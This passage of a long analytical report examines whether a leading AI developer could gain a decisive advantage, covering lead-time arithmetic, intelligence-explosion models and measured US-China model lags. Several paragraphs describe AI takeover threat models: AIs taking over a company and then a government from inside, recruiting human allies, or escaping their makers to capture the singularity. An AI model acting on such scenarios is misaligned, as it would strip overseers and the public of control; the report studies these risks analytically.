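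Suppose a field produces 100 public ideas a year and the leader has 300 ideas that nobody else has, which puts it three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 public ideas a year, those 300 ideas give a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 private ideas, as many as a 30-year lead would have required at the old pace. This is why Kokotajlo concluded that, if the leader produces only a small part of the general progress, keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

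His own illustration is two identical cars accelerating up an on-ramp, one three seconds behind the other. The distance between them grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. Something similar happens if every project keeps its ideas to itself. More realistically, the leader might discover 10% of its ideas in-house and take the other 90% from public research. This is like a strong wind supplying 90% of the leading car's acceleration and blowing just as hard on the car behind. The first car gets slightly further ahead in distance, but its lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

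Kokotajlo still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for a project that managed to keep it, and that leads of this length were reasonably common. He also thought research might be very unevenly distributed. If one corporation did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years, he thought this would probably be enough for a decisive strategic advantage.

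The invented numbers illustrate why the leader's share of research matters. Suppose the field now makes 10,000 discoveries a year, a hundred times the old pace. The leader hoards all its own discoveries, everyone else publishes, and nothing leaks. With 30% of the research, the leader adds 3,000 ideas in a year, which is all it needs. With 1%, it adds 100 a year and would need 27 years to get from 300 to 3,000. Kokotajlo's correction nearly defeats the case for a small laboratory in a crowded field, but it weakens the case much less for a firm that does a large part of the world's AI research.

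By then Christiano had agreed that a major country could pull ahead technologically and win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated, but he was sceptical that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight the United States if it could take over the government from inside, using advanced technology for lobbying and activism. He usually imagined that AIs had already taken over the company. In a comment on Grace's reading group, he pointed out that a few hundred Spaniards had twice conquered empires of millions with the help of local rebels, and suggested that an AI could find such allies too.

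Kokotajlo admitted that he was still confused. His corrected model made takeovers look difficult, but history seemed to him full of them. He tentatively predicted that a decisive advantage was more likely this time than in earlier accelerations, because spying and leaking probably wouldn't speed up as much as AI research. He had also become more interested in points of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, even if nobody can yet conquer the world.

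### What a six-month lead is worth

The *capability gap* is how much better the leader's systems are than the follower's at a given moment. It depends on both the lead time and the speed of progress, so if progress speeds up, the gap can grow enormously even when the lead time stays the same.

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of a follower on the same path. If capability doubles every six months, the leader's systems are twice as capable as the follower's. If it doubles every 0.6 months, the six-month lead amounts to ten doublings, and the leader's systems are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as capable.

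Christiano's point about the slightly worse version is much weaker on the faster path, because even perfectly smooth progress can leave everyone else far behind the leader. The leader builds a system half as good as the best one about 18 days before the best one, and the follower won't have a system that good for more than another five months.

But the gap closes again if there is a limit to how good the systems can get. Suppose both projects stop at the same ceiling, 1,024 times the starting level. To keep the sums simple, suppose also that the follower stays at the starting level until its own climb begins. With a doubling time of 0.6 months, the race goes like this:

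| Months since the leader began | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 3 | 32 | 1 | 32 times |
| 6 | 1,024 | 1 | 1,024 times |
| 9 | 1,024 | 32 | 32 times |
| 12 | 1,024 | 1,024 | None |

The follower catches up six months after the leader reaches the ceiling. With six-month doublings, the leader would take five years to reach the ceiling and the follower would still catch up six months later, but the gap would never exceed twofold.

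A lead is therefore a period of time, and faster progress makes the leader more powerful during that period without lengthening it. Whether the leader can capture the singularity depends on what it can do before the period ends. If it can disable the follower's computers in month 7, the events in the last two rows of the table never happen. If it needs a large army of robots first, the follower may catch up while the leader is still building the factories.

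This is also a reason to doubt the part of his argument that Kokotajlo kept, the conjecture that the lead needed for world domination shrinks in proportion as progress speeds up. That seems reasonable for research and perhaps for hacking. It's less plausible for building weapons in bulk or governing a conquered population, which could still take months or years even if research became a hundred times faster.

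### How far ahead is far enough

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue against countries racing each other to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as good as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. They question whether building it first would give anyone a decisive advantage.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think there may be no level of AI capability that lets its owner dominate rivals even one level below, although people who favour racing seem to imagine one. An AI at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not those only slightly behind. They cite the political scientists Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who doubt that countries can quickly turn advances in AI into military dominance. On that view, military strength depends mainly on large numbers of important weapons such as drones, and slow progress in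 robotics would limit how fast AI could produce them. A leader might therefore need to be very far ahead to overcome its rivals' nuclear deterrents.

Rivals can also keep the gap small. If each gain at the frontier takes more effort than the one before, catching up is easier than pushing ahead. Followers can also train their own models on the outputs of the leader's model, or steal the model itself. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum refer to a five-level security scale on which the highest level means that a developer can withstand top-priority attacks by well-resourced states. They put AI companies at level 2 or 3 in 2025 and thought that a few months of quick fixes would be very unlikely to raise them to 4 or 5. In the invented race above, a theft in month 6 would immediately close the 1,024-fold gap, provided the thieves had the hardware and skill to run the stolen model.

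If copying fails, a state that sees a rival about to gain power over it may turn to sabotage or even missile strikes on data centres. The danger of an attack is probably greatest before the rival gains that power, because a state that waits may lose the ability to respond. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't regard any of this as conclusive. AI might help developers defend themselves, and nobody knows how far states would go to stop one another.

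They use these doubts to change an illustrative table of payoffs. A country that races while its rival holds back now gets 3 points instead of 4, the same as if neither races, and they conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is still weakly dominant in their table, though, because it never scores worse than holding back and scores better if the rival races, by 1 point to 0. The case for restraint therefore depends on their further argument that racing makes the rival more likely to race.

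One reply to all these doubts is that an intelligence explosion would widen the gap between the leader and its rivals. If each level of AI quickly helps to produce the next, the leader might go from level 15 to level 30 before anyone could copy its work or organise an attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept for the sake of argument that an explosion is likely, but answer that a decisive strategic advantage requires somebody to stay in control of the AI, and that very fast development makes losing control more likely.

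This is a good reason for a government not to race, but it's a weaker argument against capture. An AI that escaped its makers could capture the singularity itself, which was one of Kokotajlo's main worries in 2019. Some of the other disasters they describe would leave no one in charge, such as a gradual transfer of power to many competing AI systems, or a series of disruptions that ends in collapse.

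The reply also depends on the explosion lasting long enough. In the worked example, the leader gets 1,024 times ahead only because it completes ten doublings before the follower begins. If its progress fades after three, it never gets more than eight times ahead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say a key uncertainty is whether the gains would diminish with each step.

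## How long a software-driven intelligence explosion could last

A leader could get ten doublings out of its head start or only three, depending on how the pace of research changes once AI systems do most of the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) concentrate on software in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* because software improvements feed back fastest. AI systems find a better training method, cleaner data or a more efficient way to run a model, and their improved successors start on the next round almost immediately, on the same chips. The usual calculation therefore holds hardware fixed.

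The automated workforce could match the daily output of 20 million researchers. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and AI agents in one test used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours, so OpenAI could run about 20 million such tasks a day. Chan and colleagues allow for a tenfold error in either direction, but even the low end, two million, far exceeds the thousands of people who do this work at the leading companies. The estimate assumes that AI systems match top human researchers and cost no more to run than today's. At Anthropic, AI systems completed 26% of research and development work with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1% in March.

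### When the loop speeds up

Let A stand for the quality of the software and E for the effective amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists often apply to innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The exponent λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it's lower, the gain is smaller because they partly duplicate one another's work. The other exponent, β, measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. The higher β is, the more labour each further percentage gain takes.

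While people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. After full automation it grows with A. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many automated researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Putting this into the equation and dividing by A gives the growth rate:

(1/A) × dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β), where c = k^λ

Whether growth speeds up depends on the ratio r = λ/β, the returns to research effort. Roughly, r is how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the automated workforce yields enough progress to more than double it again, so the growth rate rises and every doubling comes sooner than the last. If r is exactly 1, growth stays exponential. If r is below 1, the software keeps improving, but every doubling takes longer than the last.

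The step from A to E is the weakest. It's straightforward if A measures how efficiently a model of a given ability runs. But the available estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a model, and more efficient training gives them smarter AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective workforce still grows in proportion to A in that case, and admit that this is questionable.

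### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from the history of three subfields of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. The two exponents average λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes about 76% as long. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months for the first doubling, which is roughly the recent pace.

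The table compares this with a hypothetical fading case, in which λ is 0.7 and β is 1, so r is 0.7. Each doubling then takes 23% longer than the one before.

| Doubling | Length if r = 1.39 | Months elapsed | Length if r = 0.7 | Months elapsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.5 months | 4.5 | 4.5 months | 4.5 |
| 2nd | 3.4 months | 7.9 | 5.5 months | 10 |
| 3rd | 2.6 months | 10.5 | 6.8 months | 17 |
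| 5th | 1.5 months | 14 | 10.3 months | 36 |
| 9th | 0.5 months | 17 | 23.8 months | 107 |

In the accelerating case, nine doublings take 4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months. Research is then more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace takes about five weeks. In the fading case, the same nine doublings take almost nine years, and research ends at less than a sixth of its starting pace.

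Because r never falls in this calculation, the accelerating curve is a hyperbola that reaches infinity after about 19 months. In reality, r would have to drop below 1 before then.

A λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace, whereas models of this kind usually cap λ at 1, on the grounds that researchers get in one another's way. If λ were 1 and r stayed at 1.39, β would be about 0.72, and the pace would take about 23 months to rise tenfold.

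The uncertainty about r itself matters far more. Ho and Whitfill's 90% credible intervals, the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability, run from 0.727 to 2.094, from 0.380 to 2.708 and from 1.069 to 3.212. Two of the three include both values that would produce a runaway and values that would produce a fade. The estimates probably also have biases in both directions. Computing power grew quickly throughout the period, so some of the gains attributed to better software may have come from added computing power, which would make the estimates too high. Most of the estimates also leave out improvements developers make to a model after its main training run, which would make those estimates too low.

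Even with r below 1, there could be a burst of faster progress. In the fading case above, where λ is 0.7, if automation multiplied the research workforce by 100 overnight, research would immediately become 100^0.7, or about 25, times as fast. The software would double four times in the first month, which would have taken a year and a half at the old pace. Progress would then slow to its old pace over about 19 months, but by then the software would have doubled more than 15 times, nearly six years' worth of progress at the old pace. The laboratory would be about four years ahead of where it would otherwise have been, even though the loop had faded as a sceptic would predict.

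*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) splits r into efficiency, meaning how much research a chip can do on tasks that AI already performs, and capability, meaning the share of research tasks that AI can perform. The returns on both have to exceed 1. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that only people can do eventually hold up the whole process, and if only capability improves, the same chips are spread more thinly over more tasks. This split corrects a weakness of the simple equation, in which enough mediocre researchers can replace any brilliant one. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

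The central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). An explosion occurs in 49% of the simulations. That share is zero among the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Existing estimates of efficiency progress differ by a factor of ten, so the 49% figure reflects uncertainty in the data more than the likelihood of an explosion.

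The feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research doesn't yet seem to be self-sustaining. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that, for the loop to sustain itself, each one-point gain on an index of AI capabilities would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain in productivity has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it has been rising. They also note that the condition can hold for a while and then fail, which would produce a spurt of growth rather than a lasting acceleration.

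### Why each round takes time

The philosopher Toby Ord thinks the smooth equation itself makes an explosion look too easy. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), he points out that a person or an AI has to design, build and test each improvement before it can help with the next. The *generation time* is how long one such round takes.

Ord writes the smooth equation as dA/dt = kA^p, where p is 1 + λ − β. Any p above 1 leads to a mathematical singularity. The averages from Ho and Whitfill give a p of 1.39, which matches r only because β is close to 1.

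Now suppose p is 2, A starts at 1, and each round adds A² to it. If the gains feed back continuously, A becomes infinite in the time one round takes. If instead each round takes three months and its benefits arrive at the end, A goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 over a year. This growth is faster than any exponential, but A stays finite at every later date because only finitely many rounds can come before it.

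An infinite value therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. If Tₙ is the length of the nth round and ΔAₙ is the amount it adds, Ord's Singularity Theorem says that A becomes infinite at a finite date if and only if:

ΣTₙ converges, and ΣΔAₙ diverges to +∞

A singularity requires both that generation times shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total and that the gains add up without limit. Generations lasting 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year eventually become arbitrarily short, but their total length still grows without limit, so there is no singularity however much each one adds. Generations lasting 1, ½, ¼, ⅛ … of a year add up to two years, so a gain of one point per generation is enough.

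Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, proposed a toy model of an intelligence explosion in 1985. Suppose that chips double in speed every two years, and that AI systems running on them take over the work of improving them. After the first doubling the systems work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that half a year, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … adds up to 4, speed becomes infinite after four years. The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that speed doesn't have to double each time. It would still become infinite in a finite time if the nth generation of machines were n² times as fast as the first, but not if it were only n times as fast.

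Ord finds it very unlikely that real generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Designing a successor to the best current chipmaking technology takes decades, and improving the main stage of training takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the tools around it in seconds, but it would soon run out of useful changes if the underlying model stayed the same. If generation times do have a minimum, and each round improves the software by a constant factor, an explosion would have four phases:

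1. People do the research, and AI improves exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work, generation times fall, and the growth rate climbs.
3. Generation times reach their minimum. Growth is exponential again, but at a machine's pace.
4. The software approaches a ceiling, and growth flattens into a plateau.

Progress accelerates only in the second phase. The third phase could still bring enormous changes, and Ord warns that even a constant tenfold speed-up would produce a decade of human-paced progress every year.

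People living through the explosion would find it hard to tell which phase they were in. If monthly growth went from 10% to 20% to 30% and kept rising by 10 percentage points a month, A would remain finite at every date, even though it might look like it was approaching infinity. Some infinities would even be harmless. For example, an AI that stopped making mistakes on one kind of task would have an infinite average time between mistakes on that task, but it could still be hopeless at others.

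### What could end the burst

Researchers need chips to test their ideas, so a chip shortage could end the acceleration well before software reached any ceiling. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, analyze this problem using the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in AI research. If σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce chips by choosing and designing experiments better, and an explosion is possible whenever λ exceeds β, as before. If σ is below 1, extra researchers eventually achieve almost nothing without more chips. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as the field advances, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

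One study estimated σ, which measures how easily computing power and researchers can replace each other, from wages, staff numbers and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and the firms used far more of it per employee. On the simplest reading, σ is 2.58, which means the two replace each other easily. But the leading models also grew enormously. If a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading model, experiments became more expensive, and the estimate of σ falls to −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments rises too.

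So the same 27 data points, one per firm and year, support opposite conclusions. The data are also rough, because Whitfill and Wu applied a figure for how OpenAI divided its computing power between research and training in 2024 to every firm in every year. For the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed.

Better algorithms wouldn't solve the problem on their own, because they reduce the compute needed for small experiments and full-sized training runs by the same proportion. The best hope is that researchers get better at predicting from small tests what will work at full size, which they can already do to some extent. The most useful thing to find out about how long a burst could last is perhaps whether these predictions stay reliable as models change.

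Long training runs also limit how fast progress can accelerate. A run can take three months or more, and only five three-month runs fit into the 17 months of the accelerating example. The ninth doubling in that example takes about 15 days. To keep to that schedule, developers would have to get much more out of each run, shorten the runs, or improve finished models without retraining them from scratch. Chan and colleagues mention ways to do all three but don't know how far these methods can go.

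Data might run short in some subjects long before others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. In mathematics and coding, AI systems increasingly learn from their own attempts, since a computer can quickly check which ones succeed. AI research has a similar advantage, but in biology answers may have to come from slow, expensive experiments. Rapid progress could therefore continue in AI research after it had stalled in biology, and the AI's owner might become far better at hacking than at making medicines or weapons.

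Even unlimited chips might not speed up research as much as the equation implies. The economist Phil Trammell observes that in the standard models, enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast. *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) gives the counterexample of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers with today's tools could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to identify, install and test improvements over several rounds. Some computations in AI experiments likewise have to wait for earlier ones, and a million researchers need a way to avoid duplicating each other's work. Automated researchers can share code and results instantly, which helps, but copies of one model also share its biases.

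The long-run outcome depends on whether the tools for dividing up and combining research improve as fast as the workforce grows. If they do, the usual prediction holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, the explosion still happens, but later. If they improve just fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation speeds up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely. Hardly anyone has studied which case is most likely. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem and seeing when extra agents stop helping. His argument is especially strong for a hundredfold jump in the workforce, where the tasks most easily done in parallel would presumably run out first.

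If none of these obstacles stopped the explosion, it would stop at a limit on how good software can get, which could be far below perfect intelligence. Ord distinguishes limits on what any reasoner can know from limits on what a given kind of chip or algorithm can do. The best possible neural network might use a chip much less efficiently than the best possible program would. An explosion might stop even earlier because of some weakness in the AI that started it.

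### How much progress fits in

80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* reports a March 2025 estimate by Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research institute in Oxford. He thought the most likely result was about three years of AI progress in one year, and that up to ten years' worth was possible. The number of AI models that a given set of chips can run has recently more than tripled each year because algorithms have improved. Three years of progress at that rate would turn 10 million automated workers into about 270 million, and they would also be smarter.

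The accelerating example gives almost the same answer. The last eight of its nine doublings take just over a year, compared with three years at the starting pace. This agreement is only weak evidence, because the example has no ceiling, whereas Davidson's estimate allows for the loop running into constraints.

Nobody knows how much more efficient than a human brain AI could become. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) bases its estimates of this limit on guesses from various people, which others then reviewed. In an online discussion, one of the two researchers conceded that these estimates were especially speculative and that the range should have been much wider, with more probability on really dramatic explosions. A wider range would presumably also put more probability on explosions that stop early.

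### Is sustained acceleration plausible?

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the singularity hypothesis depends on growth assumptions that its defenders haven't justified. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he takes the hypothesis to mean that machine intelligence would grow at an accelerating rate until it exceeded human intelligence by about as much as ours exceeds a mouse's. Rapid improvement in AI today isn't enough to support this, because fast growth often levels off, as human population growth did after von Foerster's forecast. Thorstad argues that such an extraordinary claim needs extraordinary evidence, and he finds little in Bostrom. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper, he thinks many of Bostrom's examples merely describe AI improving rapidly without giving any reason to expect it.

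He also compares research with fishing in a deep pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Chipmakers kept doubling hardware capacity from 1971 to 2014, but only through very large increases in labour and capital, as their research productivity fell eighteenfold.

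The chip example supports the case for an explosion, because computing power grew much faster than research effort even as ideas got harder to find. According to 80,000 Hours, investment in semiconductors rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2011, while the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about four doublings of effort for twenty doublings of output, or an r of nearly 5. The investment figure includes money as well as labour, so r for labour alone would be lower, and chips may be an unusually favourable case.

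Diminishing returns alone can't settle the argument, because the equation already includes them as β. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had argued that feedback might overcome them. In *Rebooting the Singularity*, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson reply to recent sceptics, giving half the paper to philosophy and half to evidence from machine learning, including a new mathematical model of when strong growth occurs. They conclude that the hypothesis deserves serious attention, a much weaker claim than that it is probably true.

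Thorstad's argument is stronger on how long the growth would have to last. All the estimates of r come from a period when people did most of the research and computing power was growing fast, so they are weak evidence about what would happen after nine doublings on fixed hardware. But a lead of three or four years' worth of progress over everyone else might be enough for capture, even if machines didn't surpass us as much as we surpass mice. A burst of growth far too short to meet his definition of a singularity could produce that lead.

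### After the plateau

Software gains would remain after software stopped improving. In Davidson's most likely case, the 270 million automated workers would still be available the following year to design drugs, weapons or better chips. Their number could also keep rising, because the world's output of AI chips has been doubling roughly every year. Twice as many chips could run 540 million workers with no further improvement in software. 80,000 Hours expects the software loop to peter out fairly quickly but thinks that robots building more robots could keep speeding up the economy until they reached physical limits.

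If Davidson's three years of progress were compressed evenly into one year, a follower six months behind with the same number of chips would have about 52 million workers when the leader reached 270 million. As in the earlier race, that fivefold gap would close six months later unless the leader prevented it.

A rival that started later with a better design could overtake the leader if the leader's progress stopped because of limits in its own design or training data. Both would stop at the same level only if they reached a limit on software in general, and the one with more chips would then be ahead.

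## How long leads last in the present AI race

The six-month lag in these examples is close to what researchers measure among AI developers today. In late 2026 the best Chinese models are roughly six or seven months behind the best American ones, and the leading American companies are usually weeks or a few months apart. The lead often passes from one company to another, but American developers have built every model at the frontier since 2023, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

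### Measuring a lag in months

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were on average four months behind the best closed models. It compared them using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into a single score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the best open model available and found the latest date on which the record-holding model was not significantly better. The four-month lag is the average time between each day and the matching earlier date. The average difference in score was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

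The four-month lag is based on a generous statistical standard, which counted an open model as having caught up with an older record-holder if it came out ahead in 5% of repeated samples of the benchmark results. If the open model's actual score had to be higher than the record-holder's, the lag would be six months. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months, or about 7 points, for January 2023 to October 2025. The increase from three months to four is smaller than the two-month difference between the standards, so it's weak evidence that open models are falling further behind.

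Chinese models have been seven months behind on average since 2023, with the lag ranging from four months to fourteen. More recent estimates are similar. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, puts the lag at six and a half months across dozens of tests. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, estimated in the spring that the Chinese company DeepSeek's V4 model was about eight months behind. Its nine benchmarks included two that developers could not have trained on. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them to the public ones. This may be why CAISI's figure is a little higher.

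How far a model appears to lag can depend heavily on the test. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The British and American testing institutes then tested its hacking ability (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026). It completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of an attack on a simulated company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. Given 41 flaws in the software that runs the Chrome browser, the American models turned an average of 20 into attacks that could run arbitrary code, while Kimi K3 turned none.

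The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that the best open model of June was four to seven months behind in hacking. The model matched an Anthropic model from February on short tasks and one from the previous November on longer attacks. In October, Epoch found that the open model's successor was six to seven months behind.

A gap in test scores can't be converted into months without knowing how fast scores on that test usually rise. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 on a test called LiveBench in September, only 3% below Anthropic's best. By late November, the leading Chinese model had 47 points on a different index and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had 65, though the index had just changed its method.

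### The race among American companies

In Epoch's May scores, the best models from four American companies were within about four points of one another.

| Developer | Best model | Released in 2026 | ECI score | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 April | 159.4 | 155.8 to 167.5 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19 February | 156.6 | 154.4 to 164.9 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 156.2 | 153.1 to 164.1 |
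| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April | 155.1 | 151.5 to 163.7 |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 20 April | 151.6 | 148.4 to 159.3 |

The ranges for the four American models overlap heavily, so even their order is uncertain. Meta's April model falls between OpenAI's best models of December and early February, which puts Meta two to four months behind OpenAI.

Individual models don't stay on top for long. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year from March 2023, but Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. A company can stay ahead for longer by replacing its own model. On Epoch AI's list of record-holders, Google led for 23 days in late 2025, then four successive OpenAI models led for six months, until Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed the last of them by less than a point in June 2026. Under the May scores, however, Google would have retaken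 the lead for two weeks of OpenAI's run. Because a small revision to the scores can change the leader, no company is far enough ahead to capture a singularity with the models it has released.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the ways to catch up

In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first "reasoning" model. It had learned, largely by trial and error, to work through a problem at length before answering. Four months later DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that did much the same. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and, more speculatively, that o1 took ten times as many. After R1's release, Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that American developers use, lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day.

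OpenAI hadn't published its training method, but by releasing o1 it had shown rivals that such a method existed. Epoch compares this effect with that of the first four-minute mile. DeepSeek also had good ideas of its own, including new techniques for running models cheaply and for training them by trial and error.

*Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that R1 did not completely catch up on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, and OpenAI had already announced o1's successor, o3, a month before R1 came out. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, add that nobody really used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas the Chinese models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic's fortune. Still, a four-month lag is much shorter than the one after GPT-4, which no open model matched on WeirdML for more than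 a year.

Other laboratories then learned from R1 through *distillation*, which loosely means training one model on another's outputs. A model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) trained this way scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9%, so distillation into a small enough model loses most of R1's performance.

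Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, may be the most useful channel for a follower short of chips. Epoch's rough guess is that it cuts the computing power needed for a given level of broad ability several-fold, though probably not tenfold. Around 4 billion tokens of R1's output were enough to distil its reasoning. Anthropic has accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling its models, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens of Claude's output. But benchmarks can overstate how well a distilled model works in general use, and followers still need to do their own large-scale trial-and-error training to get models that reason well in many settings.

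Copying a method from a publication can take months. A small academic team needed seven months to come close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Even a laboratory that understood a rival's new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months for a training run. The leaders also read the followers' papers and can adopt their methods.

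Researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them, but for now the leaders probably gain more from this than the followers do. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Qian says Chinese laboratories pay about an eighth as much as American ones, but Epoch finds only a twofold difference for junior researchers after adjusting for living costs. Chinese organisations may not need many people to return, since they already employ 37% of the world's top AI researchers, compared with 32% for American ones, according to CFR's *AI's Economic Winners*.

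A follower that stole a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, would have the finished model without having to develop it. Theft is the only channel that could remove a lead overnight, and it would work even on unreleased models. The thief would still need chips to run the model in large numbers and know-how to build the next one, although a stolen model that was good at AI research could supply some of that know-how.

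A follower can also make the same discoveries independently. A shortage of chips pushes laboratories like DeepSeek to find clever ways to use fewer of them. Epoch still expects the richer companies to discover more, because testing ideas takes a lot of computing power. Google and OpenAI produced the transformer-based language model, the laws that predict how models improve with size, and reasoning models.

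Copying American laboratories seems to cut China's lag in AI by about seven months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese laboratories would be 13 to 14 months behind, twice their actual lag, if they couldn't follow the American ones closely.

### What holds followers back

The largest obstacle for Chinese developers is limited computing power. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States as a whole has a roughly sixteenfold advantage over China. American export controls limit which chips Chinese companies can buy, but for years these companies could rent the restricted chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia.

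A US rule that took effect in November 2026 restricts this too, by requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese firms. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports that Zhipu has already delayed releases for lack of chips. DeepSeek is moving to chips from the Chinese company Huawei, but by the manufacturers' figures, Nvidia's newest chip runs models about 25 times as fast as Huawei's forthcoming one. One estimate in September put the lag at three to six months for open models, and Tom's Hardware thinks it could grow to nine. It's too early to tell, because chips that Chinese companies rented before the rule helped to train the models they released this autumn. Any effect should show up mainly in 2027.

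Secrecy is the other obstacle to catching up. American companies now hide much of their models' reasoning from users and try to detect customers who are collecting outputs for training, which makes distillation harder. They also withhold some models from general release. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the preview of its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, to a group of organisations that would use it to improve their defences.

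Public comparisons leave out models that companies haven't released yet. If the leader uses each new model internally for three months before release, and its follower releases models immediately, a follower that appears seven months behind is actually ten months behind. The error disappears if both wait equally long, but outsiders usually don't know how long either waits. Chan and colleagues warn that a company could automate much of its AI research without anyone outside noticing, because it uses its strongest systems internally first.

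Holding models back also gives followers less to copy. ChinaTalk argues that if American companies delayed every release by six months, Chinese laboratories would lose about six months of new models to learn from. The gap between public models might then look smaller while the real gap stayed the same or widened.

### Catching a leader that has stopped

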